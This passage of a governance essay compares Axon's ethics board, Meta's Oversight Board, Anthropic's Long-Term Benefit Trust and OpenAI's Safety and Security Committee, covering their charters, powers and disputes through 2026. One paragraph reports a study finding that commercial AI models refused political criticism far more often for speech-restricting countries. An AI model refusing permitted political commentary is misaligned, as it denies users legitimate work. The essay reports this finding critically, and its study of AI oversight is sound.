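On the day the board first met, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and 41 other organisations sent it a letter with four demands. They wanted the board to declare some products unethical in all circumstances, starting with live face recognition on body cameras. They also wanted it to give a central place to people from heavily policed communities, make Axon pursue every way of limiting misuse by its customers, and review all the company's digital products.

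Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups to join, but most declined. One reason was that members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that Axon dropped during development. The public therefore can't see some of the cases in which the board may have done the most good. Members defended the agreements, saying that secrecy made Axon's staff more candid and that the company had agreed whenever they wanted to give journalists information the agreements might cover.

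The board adopted part of what the critics wanted. It pressed Axon to design products that police could not easily misuse, although the company had at first said it couldn't dictate its customers' policies. The board did less than the critics asked on face recognition, setting conditions for deployment and leaving open whether the technology could ever be acceptable.

### A year of work on an armed drone

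In 2021 Axon told the board it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of what followed.

Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling the border, did not deserve further consideration. The board decided to assess only the use it found most compelling. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing someone with a weapon may not get close enough to use one and may fire a gun instead. A drone could get close without endangering the officer.

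Members also wanted to know whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, and Axon agreed to fund a review of the research. Only three of the studies could say much about cause and effect:

- In Chicago, officers' overall use of force rose by 10% after they received Tasers, with no drop in their use of guns. Incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.
- In a Las Vegas training exercise, officers used Tasers in place of intermediate and more severe force, but they knew they were in no danger.
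- In Britain, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, though the researchers had not randomised which officers carried them.

Before voting, the board drafted rules for a pilot. Axon had offered general principles and basic safeguards, and the members added many more. A supervisor would have to unlock the weapon, and then a human would have to decide on every shot. Police would need approval from their local legislature (one member thought an internal policy was enough). The public could see video of each incident, and Axon would disable the weapon if a customer misused it.

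In May 2022 the members voted eight to four against a pilot, even assuming Axon would adopt all these safeguards. All 12 took the possible benefit seriously, since American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people the previous year. The four in favour thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities.

The eight who voted against mostly doubted that police would follow the rules. Departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and the law makes it hard to hold individual officers liable. The country's roughly 18,000 agencies vary widely in quality, and officers dismissed by one can find work at another. A study found that an average of nearly 1,100 previously fired officers were working in Florida each year.

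These objections hardly depend on the details of the safeguards, so members could have raised them at the start and saved much of the year. The drafting still had some value, because a company learns more from a vote against the best version of the most compelling use than from a vote against armed drones in general. Members also knew that Axon might ignore their advice, and they wanted strict controls ready if it did.

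### The announcement about schools

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun" developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. Fortune (2022) reported that Smith planned to install drones in school ceilings and have a teacher's panic button alert a trained remote pilot. Cameras in the school would help the pilot find the attacker.

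The board had briefly discussed using the drones in schools but had never evaluated that use or drafted safeguards for it. Members thought it unlikely to work, partly because attackers often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and because a drone can't open a door. Members had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Axon told the board about the plan shortly before announcing it publicly. Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first.

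Friedman said the operating principles required that consultation, and his colleagues called the announcement a breach of Axon's promise. The 2019 wording leaves some room for argument, because Axon had promised to discuss risky products before "launching" them, and in June 2022 it had not launched anything. Because the promise covered new technologies and did not mention new uses of an old one, Axon could also point out that the board had already spent a year on Taser drones.

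But Axon had also promised the board a chance to discuss a technology's pros and cons while the company was still considering it. The schools plan combined the drone with a camera network that the ION pilot did not include, and Axon publicly committed to the plan before the members could assess the combination. A warning just before a press release gives a board little chance for discussion. The members had the stronger argument, but a rule requiring consultation before any public commitment to a new use would have prevented the dispute.

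Clearer wording would not have given the board a remedy, because the principles did not specify what would happen if Axon broke them. The board had no right to delay an announcement or take a dispute to the company's directors. The two complaint routes were meant for employees and led back to Axon's leadership, and in this case the chief executive, Smith, had himself gone ahead with the announcement. He regularly attended the board's meetings, so he is unlikely to have forgotten the promise.

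The members could only resign and explain why, and nine of the 12 did so in a statement dated 6 June. They wrote that they had known the board was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but had now "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". The board disbanded soon afterwards.

### Axon's explanation and its new council

Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. In a statement carried by Police Magazine, Smith wrote that he had meant to start a conversation, and that a passion for stopping mass shootings "led us to move quickly". He added that the delivery date was only an expression of what might be possible. Axon's announcement had promised public discussion, but it had also promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024, a more detailed schedule than starting a conversation required.

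The resignations therefore had an effect that the vote did not, but they also ended the board. Members can threaten to resign several times but can resign only once, after which the company chooses their replacements.

Axon also argued for using the weapon outside schools. It told shareholders that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but did not share that analysis when The Markup asked about it. The shareholders were considering a proposal from the Jubitz Family Foundation, which wanted Axon to stop developing Taser drones and complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its own ethics board. Because Axon's promise was in writing, outsiders could at least check the company's conduct against it.

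In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, and it added a British council the next month. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council reviews "a limited number" of early products each year, and it offers a report on the council's work in 2023. Axon describes the council as independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it. In September 2023 Axon's website had no operating principles for the council, and the company appeared to have removed the old board's principles and reports.

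| | Ethics board, 2018–2022 | Advisory council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Outside members, with agendas drafted by the Policing Project | An Axon executive vice president |
| Scope | Mainly AI products under consideration or development | A limited number of early products a year |
| Published principles | Six commitments from Axon | None on Axon's website in September 2023 |
| Power over products | Advice only | Advice only |

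### Drones and face recognition up to 2026

Axon continued to pursue drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that it had no Taser drone for sale and that interest was highest in "areas of public safety", which suggests it was looking beyond schools. By 2025 it was offering Sky-Hero's indoor machines to American police. In November 2026 it announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone maker Skydio, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

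A bill in the US Congress, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Federal Aviation Administration test police drones with nonlethal weapons against active shooters. A companion bill followed in 2026, and the Office of Senator Jim Justice gives a taser as an example of such a weapon. The US Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed from the address of Axon's headquarters, lists the House bill among the issues lobbied on. Under that bill, a public agency would review the weapons, training and safety rules and report to Congress, a standing Axon's board lacked when it drafted its own pilot.

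Other companies have not waited. Tyson (2026) reported in *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray* that Campus Guardian Angel planned to put drones with pepper spray into schools in at least three states in 2026.

Axon also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon body cameras worn by up to 50 officers. The system compared passers-by with 6,341 people the police had flagged, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. Alberta's privacy commissioner objected that the police had not obtained approval, Biometric Update reported.

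Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as "not yet" and said Axon was now resuming its evaluation. This fairly describes the old board's advice, which set conditions rather than a permanent ban. But the members had intended to judge for themselves whether the technology met those conditions. Friedman, by then an outsider, told the Associated Press in a story carried by the Daily Herald that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch. Under the 2018 principles, Axon would still have had to give the board a chance to discuss the trial.

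## Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's trust: charters written before members were chosen

Axon could ignore its ethics board and then replace it because nobody outside the company held the board's money or guaranteed its powers. Facebook and Anthropic each set up a separate trust to make that harder, and wrote most of the rules before choosing who would serve. Facebook's Oversight Board judges disputed posts. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trust doesn't review AI models or approve their release.

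The two bodies share an adviser, Harvard law professor Noah Feldman. He suggested a court-like board to Facebook in 2018. He later worked on Anthropic's trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the company's outside lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

### Eighteen months without members

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the plan for a board in November 2018, and the company published a draft charter two months later. It then held six workshops and 22 round tables with more than 650 people from 88 countries.

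Kate Klonick, a law professor whom Facebook allowed to follow its team, described how people at the workshops tried out the board's future job on sample posts, including one that read "kill all men". The charter's drafters could therefore watch outsiders argue about cases before they finished writing, without needing future members to agree to anything.

The consultation affected the design. Facebook reported that people often told it to make the board independent of the company, and it promised a trust partly in response. The rest followed in this order:

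- September 2019: Facebook published the final charter.
- October 2019: It created the trust, which owns a company that employs the board's staff.
- January 2020: It published draft bylaws, although the charter had left these for the members to adopt.
- May 2020: It announced the first 20 members.
- October 2020: The board began accepting cases.

Under Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), the company chose the co-chairs, the co-chairs and the company together picked the other members, and the trustees formally appointed everyone. The trust put one step between the company and its reviewers, but Facebook had also chosen the trustees.

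Facebook gave the trust $130 million to fund six years of work, according to Lawfare. Klonick asked why a company would give away power like this, and pointed to its interest in keeping users' trust.

### What binds Meta and who can change the rules

Under the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the board's decision about a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them if it has the technical capacity.

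The board's broader powers are advisory. It can recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta can ask for its opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject the advice.

Under the bylaws, Meta also largely decides what information is "reasonably required". Meta may turn down a request if it determines that the board doesn't reasonably need the material, or if it has legal, privacy or safety concerns.

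Several parties share control over the text:

| Part | Subject | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Purpose, powers and criteria | A majority of trustees and a majority of the board, with Meta's agreement |
| Bylaws, article 1 | How the board runs itself | Two-thirds of the members, plus Meta's consent for changes to case procedures |
| Bylaws, article 2 | Meta's duties | Meta, after consultation, plus two-thirds of the members if the change removes a power from the board |
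| Bylaws, article 3 | Who may appeal, and about what | Meta, after consultation |
| Bylaws, article 4 | The trust and its company | The trustees in their role as managers, with consent from Meta and the corporate trustee |

Any change to the bylaws by Meta or the board also needs the consent of the trustees, acting as managers, and no one may withhold consent unreasonably. This prevents Meta from quietly removing one of the board's powers, a protection neither Google panel had to the same degree. The board still needs Meta's agreement to expand its scope, which excludes WhatsApp, Messenger and private messages.

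Evelyn Douek, a law professor who has followed the board closely, objected to its narrow scope from early on. At first, users could appeal to the board only when Facebook had removed a post. In April 2021, Facebook also let them appeal its decisions to leave posts up.

Her later criticism is harder to address. Meta makes an enormous number of moderation decisions, most of them automated, and she argued that the board can't oversee the system that produces them by reviewing a few individually after the fact. In 2022 users sent the board about 1.3 million appeals, and it published a dozen decisions. The members can choose cases that raise wider questions, but Meta can ignore the part of a decision that addresses those questions.

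### How cases changed the mandate

In their first decisions in January 2021, the Oversight Board's members turned the charter's call for attention to human rights norms into a separate test. They took the test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty written for governments. It requires any restriction on speech to rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

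Nobody amended the charter to require this test. Using it comes close to mandate drift, but the charter's wording gave the members some support. They also explained the test in their published decisions, so outsiders could see what the board was doing and complain about it.

One of those first cases also expanded the range of cases the board could decide. Instagram's automated system had removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer. Facebook restored the post after the board selected the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide, but the members ruled anyway. If they had accepted Facebook's argument, the company could have avoided a ruling on any embarrassing case by reversing its decision after the board selected it. The current bylaws include a short procedure for cases in which Meta has already admitted its mistake.

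The best-known case began on 7 January 2021, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. Users could not appeal account suspensions, so the board could hear the case only because Facebook referred it.

In May the members upheld the initial restriction but rejected what they called an "indeterminate and standardless penalty of indefinite suspension". Facebook's rules did not include indefinite suspension as a penalty. The members gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty and justify it. In Kaplow's terms, this meant replacing a very loose standard with something closer to a rule.

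The charter didn't mention sending a decision back to Facebook with a deadline, so the members were interpreting their powers broadly. Facebook complied in June, setting a two-year suspension and publishing a scale of penalties for violations by public figures during civil unrest.

The board had less success in getting information. It asked Facebook 46 questions in the Trump case, and the company declined to answer seven at all, including some about whether Facebook's design had made Trump's posts more visible.

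Facebook had also told the board little about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Facebook said the system covered a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check had included 5.8 million users in 2020. The board complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook then asked the board for a policy opinion on the programme.

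The members published that opinion in December 2022. They found that cross-check seemed "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights, and made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt 26 in full or in part. It refused to label the accounts of politicians and businesses that benefited from cross-check, arguing that labels could make them targets.

Cross-check is the best answer to Douek, because the members examined a whole system and got some of it changed. It also shows how much they depended on others, since they learned the programme's size from a newspaper and needed a request from Meta to give a formal policy opinion on it.

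Later bylaws explicitly gave the Oversight Board more powers. Members can now order Meta to put a warning screen over a post, and a panel can decide an urgent case within 30 days. Meta had to agree to these changes, so they came more slowly than the changes members made by deciding cases.

### Meta's policy changes in January 2025

By its fifth anniversary in late 2025, the board had made more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had implemented about three-quarters of them at least partly, or was making progress. That is a respectable figure for advice, but it counts a small change in wording the same as a costly change to a product. Meta can also raise the figure by agreeing to things it already planned.

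The figure doesn't cover decisions Meta makes without asking the board. On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, particularly about immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement for less serious violations. It didn't request a policy opinion from the board first, and no rule required it to.

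This exposed a weakness in the fixed charter, since Meta can rewrite its content policies at any time. The company changed a large part of the board's criteria without amending the board's governing documents.

The board initially welcomed a review of fact-checking, but in April it wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effect on human rights. The members could make that criticism because they had spent four years developing a test that didn't depend on Meta's policies. If they had applied only the company's rules, they would have had to follow the new ones and say little else.

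Meta did consult the board about taking Community Notes abroad. In September 2026, as Meta planned to test the system in 16 Latin American countries, the board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks in giving up independent fact-checks, according to the FinanzNachrichten article *Meta* (2026).

### Money, elections and AI in 2026

Meta's grants to the trust are irrevocable, so Meta can't take money back after a board decision it dislikes, but it can decline to give more. Under the bylaws, the trustees have to ask Meta for further funding, and Meta decides after reading the trust's reports about how effectively the board operates.

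The board has already had to cut costs, and in April 2024 it told some employees that their jobs were at risk (GigaLaw, *Meta Plans to Reduce Number of Staff Working on Oversight Board*). In May 2026, Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta would add an undisclosed amount, enough to keep the board running through 2028, so members know roughly when they will next need Meta's approval for funding.

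The Oversight Board's members haven't become noticeably friendlier to Meta. In September the board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it ordered Meta to take down a fake video of a British local politician that Meta had left up, because the video contained hate speech against refugees.

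On 20 October the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of an Instagram account linked to "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump, and about elections in Brazil and elsewhere. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The board can issue a statement faster than it can decide a case, which matters before an election, but a statement doesn't bind Meta.

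These decisions are poor evidence of capture, since a board that served Meta's interests would be unlikely to criticise it so often. A more sceptical reading is that Meta can tolerate the criticism because it does the company little harm, and an occasional rebuke makes the board more credible without changing much.

The board has also begun to look beyond Meta. In July 2026 it released a study of ten commercial AI models from six providers. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech and 14% of those involving countries with stronger speech protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. In October the board argued in its *Open Letter* (2026) to AI developers that AI needs independent oversight and that this oversight has to be designed well.

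The study is a clearer example of drift than the human rights test. The bylaws define the board's purpose in terms of content decisions and Meta's content policies, but at least five of the six providers are other companies. The staff are allowed to commission research to support the board's mandate, which gives some basis for the study. The study does little harm while it remains research. But if the board started reviewing other developers' products, a body funded by Meta would be judging Meta's competitors.

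### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance shareholders' profits against the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of such a corporation are still answerable only to shareholders. The company created the trust to give directors a reason to take the public interest seriously when the stakes are high.

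Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a yearlong search and announced them along with the trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Their power comes from a special share, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

| Share class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote |
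| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders control those seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the November 2026 listing, but those shares give neither company a say in choosing directors. Anthropic's structure therefore deals fairly well with the worry about owners that DeepMind Health's reviewers had raised.

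The trustees are at least two steps from any decision about a model. They pick directors, the directors supervise managers, and the managers decide what to test and release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar role in choosing that company's directors.

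The trustees do have some softer influence. Anthropic says they advise the board and the company's leaders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company must also notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trustees time to press their directors, but it doesn't let them block the action.

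Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Schuett and colleagues expected a body that fills its own vacancies to be more independent. Such a body can also change character without outsiders having a say.

That may have happened here. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there were four trustees and one empty seat in October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano,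 a well-known AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Trustees who choose directors may not need technical expertise, but they need to recognise when a director is failing on safety, and no public document gives them a test for that.

They have also been slow to use their main power, which is to elect directors. One of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

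### Who can overrule the trustees

Writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

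The third route has worried critics most. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule the trustees or abolish the trust, and that outsiders didn't know how many stockholders would be needed. If Amazon and Google could have done it with a few other investors, the trustees would have had little power in any dispute about money.

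He later obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, the public document that defines its shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that the votes needed to change the trust's rights under that document included separate majorities of several kinds of stock and three-quarters of the directors. He found this mildly reassuring but kept his main objections, because stockholders might be able to change the trust's rights more easily under the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

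Anthropic replies that the trust is an experiment and needs a "failsafe" in case it goes wrong. Its lawyers added that the majority required for an override rises over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. This is a reasonable argument for having some override, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise correct a trust that had become careless or eccentric. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the terms private, since investors and the public can't judge how independent the trustees are without knowing who can remove their powers.

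In June 2026 Fortune (2026) covered a paper that treated the stockholders' power to end the trust as a kill switch but still favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's. By October, loops had found nothing in the certificate that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and assumed any such power was in the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also described the trust as opaque.

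The stock market listing changed who was likely to override the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to have the most power after that.

On that reading, large investors threaten the trustees less than critics once feared, and the founders threaten them more. The trustees' directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive and the chair of the board, who are both founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than most owners to overrule the trustees for profit. They could still overrule them over a sincere disagreement about what is safe.

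Outsiders learned much of this because American securities law required Anthropic to disclose it before selling shares to the public. The trust has no duty to publish reports, explain why it chose a director or make public filings. Judged by the same standard as other review bodies, it is less accountable than DeepMind Health's panel, which had to publish every year.

### What kept them in place

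For six years, Meta has had a board that criticises it, while Google closed one panel after less than three years and another before it met. The Oversight Board's charter doesn't explain the difference very well, because it has no article on closure and a determined company could have withheld cases from the board or stopped answering its recommendations.

The trust is a better explanation. By the time the board made its first awkward decision, Facebook had already handed over years of funding and couldn't get it back. Members had contracts with a separate company, and Meta couldn't dismiss them over a ruling. Closing the board would have embarrassed Meta and saved little money. The board's limited power probably helped too, since Meta has less reason to get rid of a body that can bind it only one post at a time.

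Timing still mattered, because Facebook set up the trust when it badly needed to look accountable. Meta would have been very unlikely to offer $130 million on the same terms in January 2025. Agreeing early on money and legal form secured a concession that the company might not have made later. Agreeing early on criteria secured much less, since Meta kept control of the policies and the members developed their most independent test by deciding cases.

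Anthropic's legal form gives its trustees the power to remove the people in charge, which no member of the Oversight Board has. There is no public record of the trustees using this power against the company's wishes. Nobody can tell how well the legal form protects the trustees until they replace a director whom the founders want to keep, or the founders try to change the trust over the trustees' objections.

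## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: powers settled after a 90-day review

Anthropic's trustees choose directors and leave decisions about AI models to others, whereas OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews models and can delay their release. The committee began in May 2024 with 90 days to complete a review and very little power. Its mandate has changed twice since then, most recently through agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

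### Ninety days to make recommendations

OpenAI's board formed the committee just after the company began training its next major model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) made the committee responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board on critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to evaluate and further develop the company's safeguards over 90 days. The board would then review the results, and OpenAI would publish the recommendations it adopted, as far as safety and security allowed.

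Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of security, safety systems and preparedness (the team that assesses catastrophic risks). The people who ran OpenAI's safety work would therefore evaluate it alongside their own boss. That would be a poor design for a permanent review body, but it made some sense for a short internal study because they knew the safeguards best.

The board had set the committee's purpose, membership and deadline, but left open most of what the committee would do afterwards. The deadline probably helped. DeepMind Health's reviewers had no deadline for writing their criteria and took two years, while OpenAI's committee proposed a new mandate for itself in less than four months.

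### A new chair and a power to delay

OpenAI announced the results on 16 September 2024, about three weeks after the 90 days ended. The first recommendation in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was to turn the committee into "an independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had not been an original member, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed.

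Managers would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. Its oversight of launches, "along with the full board", would include "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The committee would also approve a new framework with clear criteria for launching a model.

This is close to a member-written charter, since the members recommended the change and the board adopted it. But the members who did the review included the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board also gave the committee its authority by unanimous written consent, so every director, including Altman, must have agreed. By the time OpenAI announced the new mandate, the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of a model called o1, when its published role was only to recommend.

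The words "along with the full board" leave it unclear whose decision would stand if the four members wanted to delay a model and the other directors didn't. The answer might be in the written consent dated 15 September, which OpenAI has not published.

### Agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, partly to raise money more easily. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It changed the plan after the two attorneys general intervened.

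Under the October 2025 agreements, only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors. The foundation holds only about 26% of the company's value, as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. The safety committee remains part of the foundation.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed public account of the committee's powers. The committee "has and will continue to have" authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. The foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

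| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the mandate | The board | The board, on the committee's recommendation | OpenAI and two attorneys general |
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Kolter, who may not sit on the company's board |
| Power over releases | Recommend | Delay, along with the full board | Require safeguards or halt a release |
| Information | Senior employees were members | Briefings and regular reports from the company | The chair also receives what the company's directors receive |
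| Criteria | None stated | A launch framework that the committee approves | The committee may be stricter than the company's risk limits |
| Changing the committee's authority | No rule announced | No rule announced | California gets advance notice of material changes |

The freedom to go beyond the company's limits resembles that of a clinical trial monitoring committee, which can stop a trial for harm before the results cross a boundary. In both cases the written criterion sets a minimum level of caution. Company directors normally owe duties to shareholders, but the agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity.

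It is less clear how much the agreements added to the committee's powers. Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed the powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The phrase "has and will continue to have" supports him. But the 2024 announcement described a power to delay that the committee shared with the full board, and Kolter spoke of the ability to "request delays", which a company could lawfully refuse, unlike a binding order. Either the 2024 announcement understated the committee's powers or the attorneys general strengthened them.

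The approval right in the promised contract must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so the attorneys general made permanent a practice the public had never been able to see. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendments, so at least one outsider can check what the committee is entitled to do.

He can also act on what he learns, because a San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's consent. Google's panels and Axon's board had no such protection. The memorandum requires advance notice, but it doesn't expressly let California block a change to the committee's authority.

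OpenAI's committee had been working for more than a year when the attorneys general got these terms, so the protection came well after its first cases. OpenAI agreed because it needed something from the attorneys general at the time, whereas Axon's members could threaten only to resign.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

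### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter could have answered that criticism in the 2025 interview, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered that question in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of the company who had become a rival.

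In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had also ended up delaying the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, opposed the restructuring, and OpenAI subpoenaed a signatory of its report, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, during the Musk litigation. The group therefore isn't a neutral observer, but its account is solid on this point because it cites transcript pages, and Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

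The testimony partly answers Weissman, since a committee of the nonprofit had made the business wait. Kolter had some interest in showing that the committee was doing its job, and his evidence helped OpenAI's defence, but he was under oath and gave a specific number. The detail needed to judge the decisions is missing. Not For Private Gain could not find out when or why the committee used its powers. A three-day delay for a missing test result would be very different from a three-month delay for a dangerous model.

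The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much. Informal delays may have mattered as much as formal ones. If a model can't launch until the committee finishes its review, a request for more data delays the launch much as an order to wait would, and is easier for everyone to accept.

Two formal requests are some evidence that the company has not captured the committee, but outsiders do not know how many models the committee reviewed or whether it should have objected more often. The company did not volunteer the number of requests, which became public because a rival sued.

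### The Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of Astra, its next family of models, because it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" after internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI attributed the slowdown to its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023 that sets out what the company must do when a model becomes dangerously capable.

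This is a good example of a written criterion affecting a decision. OpenAI had committed itself in advance, and when a test result triggered the commitment, it slowed down a product it wanted to sell. But the framework was much less help with the next step. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework specified no safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model got there.

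OpenAI already had Astra's results when it announced, on 18 August, that it would rewrite the framework. The critics called this improvising. Unlike the participants in Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiment who committed to their criteria early, OpenAI was writing rules for a model it already wanted to release.

In the company's defence, detailed safeguards for such a model would have been hard to write in April 2025, when it last revised the framework. While it worked on them, it also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the changes had come at "great cost", and expected its new security controls to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. The large run restarted on 28 August.

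The committee exists to make or check decisions such as slowing work on a model because of its test results. It is not publicly known whether it played any part in the August slowdown or in the decision to restart training. Managers may have followed the framework without consulting the committee. They may also have expected it to object to a release, in which case it influenced the decision without meeting. Without a record of what the committee knew and when, an outsider can't tell whether it deters bad launches or plays no part in stopping them.

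### What the committee knew about the July 2026 incident

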